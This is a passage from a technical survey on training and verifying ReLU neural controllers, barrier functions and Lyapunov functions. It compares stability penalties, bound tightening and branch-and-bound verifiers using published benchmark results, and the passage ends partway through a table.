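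The clusters are necessary because the boundary has to bend. If every boundary state had the same on/off pattern, $b$ would be a single affine function along the whole boundary, so the boundary would be flat and could not enclose an obstacle. Clusters allow different sides of the boundary to have different patterns.

Rescaling the weights from one layer to the next can lower this penalty, as it can RS loss, without making the network simpler.

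A larger $k$ brings the sigmoid closer to a step function but can destabilize training. In tests on a spacecraft problem, raising $k$ from 1 to 4 reduced the average number of boundary pieces from 3,842 to 3,265, and all three training runs produced a valid barrier function. At $k = 8$, only one of the three runs produced a valid barrier function, which had 1,984 boundary pieces. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to exploding gradients.

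### How this differs from making neurons stable

A stable ReLU's input must keep the same sign over the whole region, which pushes the network towards a linear function. The boundary penalty is much less restrictive, because a neuron can switch away from the boundary without being penalized, and it can be on in one cluster and off in another.

But the penalty may then not reduce the number of binary variables. For example, a neuron with input $x_1$ might be on along the right side of the boundary and off along the left. This creates few extra linear pieces, but a mixed-integer program for the whole region would still need a binary variable for the neuron.

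The penalty is computed from sampled states, not pre-activation bounds, so wide bounds cannot flatten its gradient, unlike with RS loss. However, it can miss pieces that lie between the samples, even when the penalty is low. This affects only verification speed, because the verifier finds the pieces itself.

### Results for a drone and a spacecraft

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty on two simulated problems. In one, a drone with three state variables steers around a tree trunk. In the other, a spacecraft with six state variables must keep a minimum distance from a target. The table gives the number of boundary pieces for each penalty weight. Coverage is the share of the safe region that the barrier function certifies, and the last column gives coverage as a fraction of the coverage without the penalty.

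| Problem | Hidden layers | No penalty | Weight 1 | Weight 10 | Weight 50 | Relative coverage at weight 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 2 of 8 | 26 | 25 | 23.3 | 13.3 | 1.006 |
| Drone | 2 of 16 | 116 | 119 | 111 | 98 | 1.055 |
| Drone | 4 of 8 | 40 | 38 | 36 | 13 | 0.937 |
| Drone | 4 of 16 | 156 | 170 | 147 | 64 | 1.038 |
| Spacecraft | 2 of 8 | 2,868 | 2,753 | 1,559 | 418 | 1 |
| Spacecraft | 4 of 8 | 6,371 | 6,218 | 3,055 | 627 | 1 |
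| Spacecraft | 2 of 16 | not verifiable | 204,175 | 68,783 | 13,930 | not reported |

The clearest success is the spacecraft network with four layers of eight neurons, where the number of pieces fell from 6,371 to 627 with no change in coverage. The paper's text gives the original number as 6,218, which is the table's figure for a penalty weight of 1, but the reduction is about tenfold either way.

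Without the penalty, verification of the spacecraft network with two layers of 16 neurons timed out because the boundary had too many pieces. The heaviest penalty left 13,930 pieces, about 7% of the number at weight 1. The paper gives no coverage for this network at any weight, so it is unclear whether the penalized versions passed verification.

On the drone network with four layers of eight neurons, the penalty reduced the number of pieces from 40 to 13, but it also reduced coverage of the safe region from 91.9% to about 86%. Coverage rose slightly in the other three drone networks. The penalty worked much less well on the network with two layers of 16 neurons, where even at its heaviest weight it removed only 16% of the pieces.

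A weak penalty sometimes increased the number of pieces, from 116 to 119 in one drone network and from 156 to 170 in another. These increases may be due to chance. In what appears to be the same spacecraft setting, Zhang and colleagues report 3,055 pieces in one experiment and 3,265 in another, a difference of 7%.

### How much time fewer pieces save

Zhang and colleagues do not compare verification times with and without the penalty. Their timing experiments compare verifiers on the same networks, so the speedups come from their new verifier. For two spacecraft networks, it took 9.8 and 60.1 seconds, while the method from Zhang, Wu and colleagues, in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, took 179 and 299 seconds.

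The timings give a rough estimate of how much time the penalty saves. The slower of the two networks had 4,918 boundary pieces, so each piece took about 12 milliseconds. At that rate, 6,371 pieces would take 78 seconds and 627 pieces about 8 seconds.

For Lyapunov functions, Yarbrough and colleagues derive a worst-case cost for listing and checking all the pieces in continuous time:

$$O\big(L\,M\,m^{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor} + M\,T\big).$$

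Here $L$ is the number of hidden layers, $M$ the number of pieces, $m$ the number of switching hyperplanes, $n$ the number of state variables, and $T$ the time to check one piece. Both terms are proportional to $M$, which supports using the number of pieces to measure verification work.

But $T$ varies widely between systems. For the Lorenz system, which has three state variables, checking 10,868 pieces took 11.7 seconds. For a two-joint robot arm with a neural controller, checking 3,010 pieces took 143 seconds, or about 44 times as long per piece. The arm's dynamics are more complicated, and the verifier has to bound them on every piece.

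The time per piece can also vary within one system. In tests of an earlier version for networks with one hidden layer, Yarbrough and colleagues checked two Lyapunov candidates for the same pair of coupled oscillators. One had 14,474 pieces and took 390 seconds. The other had about sixty times as many pieces (876,655) but took only about four times as long (1,519 seconds). When there are fewer pieces, they are usually larger, and bounds on nonlinear dynamics tend to be looser over larger pieces. Reducing the number of pieces tenfold may therefore reduce the time by less than tenfold.

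Listing the pieces can still be much faster than verifying the whole region at once. On the robot arm, the verifiers alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck both timed out after one hour. On the Lorenz system, however, Vibecheck took 8.4 seconds, while the method of Yarbrough and colleagues took 11.7.

### Later work on barrier functions

Later research has mainly improved the verification of barrier functions. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the closed loop is fixed, a verifier does not need separate checks where pieces meet. If ten pieces share a point, the earlier approach may have to consider $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ combinations, while the new one checks at most ten pieces.

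Ren and colleagues' verifier still slows down sharply as networks grow. On a linear system with four state variables, it took 9.6 seconds for a layer of 16 neurons, 88 seconds for 32, and 9,993 seconds for 48. A penalty that reduces the number of boundary pieces could therefore help, but their method does not change how networks are trained.

Other methods make the number of pieces less important. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) bounds the network and its gradient over ranges of states. The slope of a ReLU is known exactly if the ReLU is stable over such a range, and otherwise can only be bounded between 0 and 1. Stable neurons should therefore tighten the bounds on the network and its gradient, whether or not they reduce the number of pieces along the boundary.

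*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) makes the proof part of training by computing a set that contains the whole boundary and including it in the loss. The barrier function is therefore valid once training converges. More complex dynamics tend to need a more detailed enclosure of the boundary.

### What could carry over to Lyapunov functions

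A Lyapunov function must decrease throughout the verified region, so verification has to cover all of its linear pieces there. In continuous time, checking only the boundary of a sublevel set would prove that trajectories stay inside, but not that they converge. In discrete time, it would not even prove that they stay inside, because a state in the interior could leave in one step without landing on the boundary.

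The penalty would therefore have to compare states from the whole region. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* is a useful precedent because its penalty is not limited to a boundary.

This 2024 paper penalizes a neuron whose input has opposite signs at two states in the same training batch. Its verifier uses branch and bound with one binary variable per ReLU, so the setting is also closer to a Lyapunov check by mixed-integer programming.

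Clusters would have to avoid spanning the goal, because $V$ must bend there. For example, $V(x) = |x_1| + |x_2|$ is linear on each quarter of the plane, so training with one cluster per quarter would change this function little. A single cluster around the goal would push the patterns on opposite sides to be more alike, which conflicts with the requirement that $V$ be positive on both sides.

The design of the network can also limit the number of pieces. Yarbrough and colleagues fix all the constants in the first layer of $V$ at zero, so every first-layer switching hyperplane passes through the goal. In their Lorenz network, which has three state variables and 24 first-layer neurons, this limits the first layer to at most 554 pieces instead of 2,325. They chose this design mainly to guarantee a corner at the goal. They also found that training converged faster and more reliably than when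 only $n$ of the constants were zero. The restriction may make the first layer less expressive, but deeper layers can still add bends elsewhere.

In discrete time, the change in $V$ depends on the on/off patterns of the controller and of the two copies of the Lyapunov network, one for the present state and one for the next, so the list $\phi(x_t)$ would have to include all three. Comparing only the patterns of the present-state copy could leave many pieces that come from the controller or the next-state copy.

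The designer could also reduce the number of binary variables by using the verifier's cells as the clusters, but would still have to use the pre-activation bounds for each cell to confirm which neurons are stable there. This combination is untested.

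## Fixing binary variables in the solver without changing the networks

A verifier can remove some binary variables without changing the network. If a neuron never switches but its bounds are too loose to show this, tighter bounds can prove it stable, and it no longer needs a binary variable. This is most useful when the controller is already finished. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, point out that training a network specially for the solver is not always feasible.

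### Three ways to bound a neuron

Interval bound propagation ignores dependencies between neurons in the same layer. The verifier can account for them by maximizing and minimizing each neuron's input over the verified region, subject to the constraints that describe all earlier layers. This takes two linear programs per neuron if the verifier relaxes the binary variables. Keeping them binary requires two mixed-integer programs per neuron but gives the exact range.

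For example, let $x$ lie between −1 and 1, and let a second-layer neuron have the input

$$\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5) + b.$$

| Method | Bounds on the input | Proves the neuron always on if |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | $b - 0.5$ and $b + 1$ | $b \ge 0.5$ |
| Linear programs | $b - 0.25$ and $b + 0.75$ | $b \ge 0.25$ |
| Mixed-integer programs | $b$ and $b + 0.5$ | $b \ge 0$ |

With $b = 0.3$, linear programs are enough to remove the binary variable, but with $b = 0.1$, removing it requires mixed-integer programs. With $b = -0.2$, the neuron switches between active and inactive across the inputs, so no bound can remove the variable.

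The verifier works forward through the layers, using each layer's bounds to tighten the programs for the next, and can process the neurons within a layer in parallel. Even so, *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) warns that solving the linear programs scales badly with deep and large networks. Mixed-integer programs take far longer to solve, and those for the last layers can be almost as hard as the original check. If the solver runs out of time on one of them, its best bound so far is still valid.

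Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, compared the bounds from linear and mixed-integer programs on 96 MNIST classifiers. The bounds were very similar. The worst case was in a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, where a bound from a linear program was twice as large as the exact one. The difference grew exponentially from layer to layer.

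Badilla and colleagues then used the bounds to search for small image changes that alter a classifier's answer, with a one-hour time limit. Exact bounds let the solver finish the most problems, but bounds from linear programs did better overall at getting within 1% of the optimum. On shallow networks, even a crude bound that uses one worst-case value for a whole layer worked as well as the others. Exact bounds were best only for the deepest networks. They therefore recommend bounds from linear programs as a rule of thumb.

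### Why bounds loosen with each time step

In a closed loop, the bounds have to pass through both the controller and the dynamics. For the moving point with $\pi(x) = -x$, starting between −1 and 1, the true range shrinks by 10% per step, while the interval range grows by 10%. After four steps, the point is within 0.66 of the goal, but the interval bound is 1.46. After twenty steps, they are 0.12 and 6.7.

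Linear programs would give the exact range here because this controller is linear. With unstable ReLUs, the relaxation loosens the bounds at every step. Sosnin and Tsay (2024) compared bounds for a ReLU controller over three steps in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*. Only the exact bounds shrank. All the others grew exponentially, and the interval bounds grew fastest.

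Their main experiments used a linear system with four state variables and two commands. They trained 100 deep controllers (six layers of 10 neurons) and 100 wide ones (one layer of 60) to imitate model predictive control. For each controller, they solved a mixed-integer program to find how far the state could get in a random direction after four steps. Each program contained four copies of the controller, with 240 ReLUs in total.

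The table also includes three methods between intervals and exact bounds. CROWN passes linear functions of the inputs through the network instead of fixed numbers, so it tracks some dependencies between neurons. The other two use linear programs, one with the big-M encoding and one with a tighter encoding that splits each neuron's weighted sum into four parts. The relaxation gap is a percentage of the true optimum, and solve times are averages over the networks that every method solved within an hour.

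| Bounds | Deep: gap | Deep: bounding time | Deep: solve time | Deep: solved | Wide: bounding time | Wide: solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2,217,424% | 0.03 s | 996 s | 76 | 0.03 s | 63 s |
| CROWN | 463,992% | 1.4 s | 933 s | 73 | 0.5 s | 76 s |
| Linear programs, big-M | 5,016% | 9.4 s | 423 s | 86 | 3.6 s | 44 s |
| Linear programs, tighter | 3,134% | 85 s | 272 s | 96 | 36 s | 30 s |
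| Mixed-integer programs | 40% | 1,126 s | 5.7 s | 100 | 431 s | 7.8 s |

For a single solve of a deep controller, the tighter linear programs gave the lowest total time, about 357 seconds. Computing exact bounds took more time than it saved, but the same bounds can be reused for every direction, so they are the fastest choice from about four directions onwards. For the wide controllers, ordinary linear programs reduced the total only from 63 to 47 seconds, because interval bounds are already fairly tight in a shallow network.

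Sosnin and Tsay also computed the largest difference between each network and the original controller over a single step. For the deep networks, exact bounds took 5.5 seconds to compute but reduced the average solve time by less than a third, from 1,238 to 885 seconds. Sosnin and Tsay suggest that most of the difficulty comes from encoding the model predictive controller, which tighter network bounds do not affect. The speedup from tighter bounds could be similarly limited in a Lyapunov check if the dynamics make up much of the program.

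Although a Lyapunov check covers only one time step, its bounds pass through nine layers in the pendulum program of Dai and colleagues (two controller, two clamp, two dynamics and three Lyapunov layers). This compares with 24 layers for the deep controllers over four steps and four for the wide ones, so the benefit of tightening may fall between what the deep and wide controllers gained. Sosnin and Tsay did not count how many neurons became stable, so it is unclear how much of the speedup came from removing binary variables and how much from a tighter relaxation.

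### Neurons that become stable during the search

A neuron that switches somewhere in the verified region may still be stable in one branch of the solver's search. Suppose $x_1$ lies between −1 and 2 and $x_2$ between −2 and 1, and two neurons have the inputs

$$y_1 = x_1 - 7x_2 + 6, \qquad y_2 = 5x_1 - x_2 - 7.$$

The bounds are −2 and 22 for $y_1$, and −13 and 5 for $y_2$, so both neurons are unstable. In the branch where the first neuron is off, $7x_2$ must be at least $x_1 + 6$. Since $x_2$ is at most 1, $x_1$ is also at most 1, and $y_2$ is at most −3. The second neuron is therefore off throughout this branch, so the solver doesn't have to split on it there.

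VeriStable, the verifier in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, looks for such neurons while it searches. In each branch, it selects the undecided neurons whose upper or lower bound is closest to zero. For each one, an optimization solver tightens the nearer bound first. If that bound reaches zero, the neuron is stable in that branch. Otherwise, the solver tightens the other bound too.

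The paper tested this on 51 robustness problems for MNIST classifiers, chosen because two leading verifiers could not solve them within 200 seconds. With a 900-second limit, the basic search solved 4 problems, and adding only the stability step raised this to 6. Exploring many branches in parallel, with occasional restarts, solved 17 without the stability step and 48 with it. The step found most of its stable neurons early in the search, where each one removes the largest part of the tree.

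These networks had between 700 and 5,100 neurons, many more than the controllers in this field have. A small controller has fewer neurons to fix, but checking them all in every branch would also take less computation.

### Replacing the mixed-integer program

Yang and colleagues avoid binary variables by splitting the state space instead of the neurons. Their verifier, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, propagates linear bounds through the whole closed loop on a GPU. If the bounds are too loose to prove the condition on a box, it splits the box into smaller ones and repeats the check on each. It preferentially splits at the goal, where the margin shrinks to zero. It also handles functions such as sines directly, so the dynamics don't need a piecewise affine approximation.

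They also relax what the verifier has to prove. For some level $c$, every state $x_t$ in the verified region $\mathcal{B}$ must satisfy

$$\big(V(x_{t+1}) \le (1-\epsilon_2)\,V(x_t)\ \text{ and }\ x_{t+1} \in \mathcal{B}\big)\quad\text{or}\quad V(x_t) \ge c.$$

States with $V(x_t) \ge c$ no longer have to meet the decrease condition. For the moving point with $V(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, this certifies the whole square instead of only the disc inside it. A mixed-integer program could use the same idea, since $V(x_t) \le c$ is a linear constraint on the output of an encoded Lyapunov network.

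Yang and colleagues compared their verifier with that of Wu and colleagues on networks trained with the latter's code.

| System | State variables | Mixed-integer programs | Propagated bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 7.8 s | 11.3 s |
| Vehicle on a path | 2 | 13.3 s | 11.7 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 448 s | 129 s |
| Planar drone | 6 | 1,935 s | 217 s |

They attribute the better scaling to avoiding mixed-integer solvers. But Wu and colleagues gave every ReLU in a program the same loose bounds, so a better mixed-integer encoding might have narrowed the gap.

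The comparison also revealed an error in the planar drone result. The code was supposed to leave out a small box around the goal, but it left out every state with at least one coordinate within 0.1 of zero. In six dimensions, that is about 47% of the verified region. With the error corrected, the code could not finish training for the drone, so the region of attraction that Wu and colleagues reported has no valid proof.

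The next table gives verification times for the networks that Yang and colleagues trained themselves. In the last two rows, the controller receives only part of the state, so a second network, called an observer, estimates the rest. The estimation errors count as additional state variables.

| System | State variables | Neurons in $V$ | Neurons in controller and observer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
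| Pendulum | 2 | 40 | 32 | 33 s |
| Vehicle on a path | 2 | 40 | 32 | 39 s |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | none (quadratic) | 16 | 1.1 hours |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | none (quadratic) | 40 | 94 s |
| 2D quadrotor with lidar | 8 | none (quadratic) | 32 | 8.9 hours |

Verifying the quadrotor with 16 neurons took about 120 times as long as verifying the pendulum with 72. The number of state variables appears to affect this kind of verifier's running time much more than the number of neurons does, so making neurons stable may save less time than it does in a mixed-integer program. It would still help, because linear bounds are exact at a stable neuron.

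During training, Yang and colleagues search for counterexamples by gradient ascent, which takes much less computation than running the verifier. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) builds on their setup and adds branch and bound to training.

### Cutting away states that need no further check

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) speeds up the same verifier with linear constraints it has already computed. Bounds that are too loose to prove the condition on a whole box often still prove it on part of the box. The states left to check satisfy a linear constraint $a^\top x + d \le 0$, and the verifier can discard the rest. Fixing a neuron on or off gives a constraint of the same form.

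The cheaper of their two methods, relaxed clipping, shrinks the box to fit the constraint. If the box has centre $m$ and radius $r$, each coordinate with $a_i > 0$ gets the new upper limit

$$x_i \le \frac{-d - \sum_{j \ne i} (a_j m_j - |a_j|\, r_j)}{a_i},$$

unless the old limit was lower. A coordinate with $a_i < 0$ gets a new lower limit from the same expression. In the example with two neurons, fixing the first one off shrinks the ranges to −1 to 1 for $x_1$ and 5/7 to 1 for $x_2$. The upper bound on $y_2$ falls from 5 to about −2.7, which is enough to show that the second neuron is off.

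Complete clipping tightens the bounds of individual neurons directly, and in the example it finds the exact upper bound of −3. For a single constraint, the linear program for each bound reduces to a problem in one variable, which the verifier can solve exactly by sorting a short list of numbers. For several constraints, the verifier improves one variable at a time, so the bounds are valid but may not be the tightest. On an aircraft collision-avoidance network, complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round, while Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds and produced about equally accurate bounds.

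Zhou and colleagues tested both methods on lsnc, a competition benchmark of Lyapunov checks. Every version verified the same 40 cases.

| Method | Subproblems | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 142 million | 115 s |
| Relaxed clipping | 92 million | 99 s |
| Complete clipping | 5.3 million | 84 s |

Complete clipping removed 96% of the subproblems but cut the running time by only 27%, because each remaining subproblem took longer. Clipping every unstable neuron was fastest on the lsnc control benchmark, but on several image classifiers it was slower than choosing about 20 per layer. Small control networks therefore seem well suited to the method.

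Clipping mattered more on two harder quadrotor checks, which the verifier could not finish in three days without it. With relaxed clipping, the verifier finished one in 58 hours. With complete clipping, it finished that one in 22 hours and the other in 29. Both checks cover only a thin shell of states, where $V$ lies between 0.2 and 0.20001 in one case and between 2.0 and 2.1 in the other. They exclude states near the goal and do not prove convergence by themselves.

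### Tightening compared with training

Tightening the bounds leaves the controller unchanged, but it cannot remove the binary variable for a ReLU that really does switch between active and inactive. Removing that switch requires changing the network, which training can do. In the four-step problem, the deep controllers still had an average relaxation gap of 40% with exact bounds, so the solver still had to branch.

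Exact bounds are also harder to justify in joint training, because the verifier needs new ones in every round and can rarely reuse them. Sosnin and Tsay solved about 480 linear programs to bound 240 ReLUs, which took 9.4 seconds, or roughly 0.02 seconds per program. At that rate, bounding the roughly 50 ReLUs in Dai and colleagues' pendulum program would take around two seconds per round. Over several rounds, this could exceed the 8.4 seconds that their entire joint training took on a small region. The extra time would matter much less for the 2D quadrotor, where training took 948 seconds.

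Some of the speedups from training would be smaller if the baseline network were solved with tighter bounds. If tightening made Tsay's unpenalized Himmelblau network three times faster to solve, as it did for the Peaks networks of Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, the width penalty's 3,500-fold speedup would still be more than 1,000-fold. But the benefit of tightening varies greatly between networks.

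Image classifiers provide better evidence that training helps even when the bounds are tight. Xiao and colleagues used linear programs to tighten the bounds of every network, whether or not it was trained with RS loss, and the loss still made solving 4 to 13 times faster on MNIST. Changing the network can also speed up the bound computation itself. Badilla and colleagues found that stronger weight penalties and pruning did this, especially for exact bounds.

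Plate, Hahn and colleagues compare weight penalties and bound tightening on the same three surrogate-model benchmarks. For Lyapunov checks, Yang and colleagues come closest to a combined test. They add an $\ell_1$ penalty during training to make their bound-based verification easier, but they give no results without the penalty, so its contribution is unknown. No Lyapunov study covered here compares networks trained with and without a stability penalty under both loose and tight bounds. That comparison is needed to tell how much of the verification speedup gained through training could come from a better verifier instead.

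## Adding the penalties to joint training, and what happens to the controller

Nobody appears to have trained a controller and a Lyapunov function with and without a ReLU stability penalty, then verified both versions with a mixed-integer program. A short search of preprints up to late 2026 found no such paper, but could have missed one. The method below therefore combines published parts, taking the violation loss from Dai and colleagues and the penalties from work on image classifiers and surrogate models.

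### A training step with penalties

Dai and colleagues measure how far a sampled state violates positivity and decrease by

$$\eta_1(x) = \max\big(0,\ \epsilon_1|Rx|_1 - V(x)\big), \qquad \eta_2(x) = \max\big(0,\ V(f(x,\pi(x))) - (1-\epsilon_2)V(x)\big).$$

They keep two sets of samples, $X_1$ and $X_2$, because the two programs return different counterexamples. With penalties, the training loss becomes

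$$|\eta_1(X_1)|_p + |\eta_2(X_2)|_p + \lambda_\pi P_\pi + \lambda_V P_V + \lambda_V^+ P_V^+.$$

Here $|\cdot|_p$ combines the violations of all samples into one number, such as their mean or their maximum. $P_\pi$ is the stability penalty for the controller, $P_V$ for the present-state copy of the Lyapunov network and $P_V^+$ for the next-state copy. Each $\lambda$ is a weight that the designer chooses. The distance penalty is a sensible choice for all three, since it acts only on unstable neurons and keeps its gradient on wide boxes. One training step then works as follows:

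1. Propagate the verified region through the controller, the clamp and the dynamics network with interval arithmetic. This gives the controller's pre-activation bounds and a box that contains every next state.
2. Propagate the verified region through one copy of the Lyapunov network and the next-state box through the other.
3. Compute the penalties from these bounds and the violations from the samples.
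4. Take a gradient step on both networks.

The bounds have to be recomputed at every step because the weights change. $P_V^+$ also changes the controller, because the controller's commands determine the size of the next-state box. The dynamics network stays fixed, so the designer has to simplify it before joint training starts.

Without the penalties, the loss does not encourage networks that are fast to verify. The bounds $l$ and $u$ appear only in the big-M encoding, and once a binary variable is 0 or 1, they no longer affect the neuron's output. The worst violation is therefore the same whether the bounds are loose or tight. This also holds for the min-max variant of joint training, which directly reduces the worst violation that the solver finds.

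Adding penalties requires two changes to the procedure, the first of which is to the stopping rule. Dai and colleagues end a round of gradient descent when the loss reaches zero, but the penalized loss stays positive as long as any penalized ReLU is unstable. The rule should therefore depend only on the violations.

The penalties must also not outweigh rare counterexamples. Averaging violations over 1,000 samples in the loss divides the gradient from a single counterexample by 1,000, so a penalty with a similar gradient and a weight of 0.01 would have ten times the effect. Using the maximum violation instead of the mean gives the worst sample its full weight.

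Once no sample violates a condition, only the penalties still have a gradient, and they can push the networks back into violation. A safety margin also helps prevent this. Wu and colleagues add a constant $\eta$ inside their version of $\eta_2$, so the loss keeps a gradient until $V$ falls by at least $\eta$. Training can then settle where the drop is smaller than $\eta$ but still positive. The drop is always tiny very close to the goal, so the margin should apply only outside a small neighbourhood of it.

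### Conflict with the decrease condition

A penalty can remove bends that the Lyapunov function needs to satisfy the decrease condition. For example, the system that rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10% at each step had a Lyapunov function with four bends at the goal. Suppose two of them come from the 1-norm $|x_1| + |x_2|$, and the other two come from four ReLUs in the Lyapunov network with inputs $x_1 + x_2$, $x_1 - x_2$ and their negatives.

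Each of these ReLUs has bounds of −2 and 2 on the square from −1 to 1, so its distance to stability is 2. Moving its constant away from zero in either direction lowers the penalty. If training raises all four constants to 0.01, the network's bends no longer pass through the goal, and $V$ rises from the state $(r, 0)$ whenever $r$ is below about 0.029.

The states where $V$ rises make up less than 0.1% of the square. Random samples would mostly miss them, so the problem would appear only when the solver returned a counterexample. Training could then alternate between removing these bends and restoring them. One remedy is to exempt a few neurons from the penalty and fix their constants so that they switch at the goal, but the designer would have to guess how many such neurons the system needs.

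The penalty has little effect on some Lyapunov networks. For the cart-pole, Wu and colleagues set every bias in $V$ to zero, which guarantees $V(0) = 0$. The input to every first-layer neuron is then zero at the goal and takes both signs around it, so no penalty can make these neurons stable. Deeper neurons can still become stable, for example if all their incoming weights are positive.

Wang and colleagues face a similar conflict when they enlarge the region of attraction, because the same step can break the decrease condition. They solve a small linear program to find a direction that enlarges the region without, to a first approximation, increasing the worst violation. The same technique could find steps that lower a stability penalty without increasing the violation, but this is untested.

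### Growing the verified region

Dai and colleagues start with a small box and enlarge it in stages, beginning each stage with the weights from the previous one. For the pendulum, the box grows fivefold in each coordinate. Wang and colleagues also enlarge the region gradually and report that training converges more reliably.

A neuron can lose its stability as the box grows. For example, the input $2x_1 - x_2 + 4$ ranges from 1 to 7 on the box from −1 to 1, but from −11 to 19 on the box from −5 to 5. A first-layer neuron stays stable when the box grows fivefold only if the centre of its input range on the small box is at least five radii from zero. The number of binary variables can therefore jump at the start of a stage, before any weight has changed.

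The designer could compute the penalty on the final box from the start, while checking the Lyapunov conditions only on the current one. This would avoid training for ReLU stability that a later stage will undo. But it might also remove useful bends too early. A linear controller is often good enough near the goal, and the controller needs its bends further out, where the motors reach their limits. The early stages don't sample those outer states, so there are no Lyapunov violations there to counteract the penalty. A possible compromise is to compute the penalty on the next stage's box.

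If the penalty turns off an ordinary ReLU throughout the box, the ReLU has no gradient at any sample, so training cannot revive it until the box includes states where it is on. Dai and colleagues use leaky ReLUs, which avoid this problem because they keep a small slope for negative inputs.

When verification checks a sublevel set of $V$ instead of a fixed box, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the region of attraction, because a steeper $V$ has a smaller sublevel set, which narrows the controller's bounds. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* describes a related loophole, where training can make $V$ large almost everywhere to satisfy conditions that apply only where $V$ is below some level. The paper adds a loss term that favours a large region, and training with the penalties would need one as well.

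### When the extra training time pays off

Suppose joint training takes $K$ rounds, and each round spends a time $G$ on gradient steps and $S$ on solving. The total time is

$$T = K\,(G + S).$$

If a penalty multiplies the gradient time by $a$, makes solving $s$ times faster and changes the number of rounds to $K'$, the new total is

$$T' = K'\left(aG + \frac{S}{s}\right).$$

A penalty that doubles the gradient time ($a = 2$) without changing the number of rounds saves time only if gradient steps took less than $(s-1)/(2s-1)$ of the original total time. That is 33% for a twofold speedup and 43% for a fourfold one. If gradient steps took more than half the original time, no speedup can make up for the added gradient time.

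The counterexample method of Dai and colleagues took 948 seconds on average for the 2D quadrotor on a small box. They do not say how much of this was solving, so the table shows several possible shares, each with gradient time doubled and solving four times faster.

| Share spent on gradient steps | Total without penalty | Total with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 948 s | 569 s |
| 40% | 948 s | 901 s |
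| 50% | 948 s | 1,067 s |

Extra rounds can cancel the speedup. If the original run had ten rounds and spent 20% of its time on gradient steps, the penalized run would still be faster with 16 rounds, but not with 17.

The average of 948 seconds also leaves out two runs that timed out after six hours. If it covers the other eight of ten runs, counting each timeout as six hours would raise it to about 5,080 seconds. A penalty that made one more run in ten time out could therefore add more time than it saved.

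For the pendulum, the same method took only 8.4 seconds on a small box, so tuning a penalty would take longer than it could save. A speedup would help most with the 3D quadrotor, where the min-max method took 65.7 hours, averaged over three runs. It solves the programs before every gradient step, and the penalty adds only a quick pass of interval arithmetic. If solving takes nearly all the time, a fourfold speedup would cut the total to about 16 hours. A designer could then try three penalty weights in 49 hours, less than the original run took.

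Dai and colleagues suspect that the counterexample method timed out on the 3D quadrotor because it overfits to the counterexamples it has collected. Faster solving would allow more rounds in the same time but would not fix the overfitting.

A stability penalty also saves less time when training calls the solver less often. When a gradient search finds most of the counterexamples, as in the method of Wu and colleagues, the penalty mainly speeds up the final proof.

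### The closest published tests

The closest experiment on a controller uses a penalty on reachable sets, the sets of states that the system can reach after each step. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, compute a box around each reachable set by propagating linear bounds through the closed loop. They then penalize the total volume of the boxes:

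$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \prod_i (\bar{x}_{t,i} - \underline{x}_{t,i}),$$

where $\underline{x}_{t,i}$ and $\bar{x}_{t,i}$ are the lower and upper bounds on coordinate $i$ at step $t$.

A ReLU controller for a simple vehicle model was trained twice, with penalty weights of 0.05 and 4. The two controllers drove the vehicle along almost identical paths, but the bounds were much tighter with the heavier penalty. This suggests that a controller can become easier to verify without behaving differently. But the evidence consists of plots for one task, and the experiment didn't include a Lyapunov function, binary variables or a controller trained without the penalty.

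A linear controller isn't always easier to verify. In the same paper, Chaudhury and colleagues trained an affine controller whose simulated paths avoided the obstacles, but its bounds were so loose that they overlapped one. The bounds for a controller with 64 ReLUs stayed clear. The vehicle's dynamics are nonlinear, so some looseness remains even when the controller has no ReLUs that switch on and off.

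*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound* comes closest among Lyapunov methods. It divides the verified region into boxes and computes an upper bound on the violation in each. Training lowers these bounds and splits any box that remains unproven. For the 2D quadrotor, verification took 49 seconds, compared with 1.1 hours for the controllers of Yang and colleagues, and the region of attraction was 16 times larger. When the controller received only part of the state, verification time fell from 8.9 to 0.8 hours and the region was 164 times larger.

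Training for a faster proof therefore doesn't have to shrink the region of attraction. But the comparison changes the whole training method, and the verifier starts from the boxes that training produced, so the networks alone don't account for the speedup. The method uses neither a ReLU penalty nor mixed-integer programming. It may be the better approach, because a bound on the violation reflects how much each neuron matters to the proof, while a stability penalty treats all neurons alike.

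The quadrotor networks in the LSNC-ReLU benchmark of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* come from this method, so a ReLU penalty tested on them would have to improve on networks already trained for easy verification.

### Measuring the quality of the controller

A faster proof has little value if the controller becomes much worse. The table defines five measures and lists whether any study reports each one with and without a stability penalty or pruning.

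| Measure | Definition | Reported with and without? |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of the region of attraction | Volume of the certified set where $V(x) \le c$ | No study found for Lyapunov functions. Zhang, Gao and colleagues report the certified share of the safe region for barrier functions. |
| Rate of decrease | Largest $\epsilon_2$ for which $V(x_{t+1}) \le (1-\epsilon_2)V(x_t)$ throughout the region | No study found |
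| Success in simulation | Share of random starting states from which the real dynamics reach the goal | No study found for neural controllers. Liu, Zhou and colleagues report task performance with pruned dynamics networks. |
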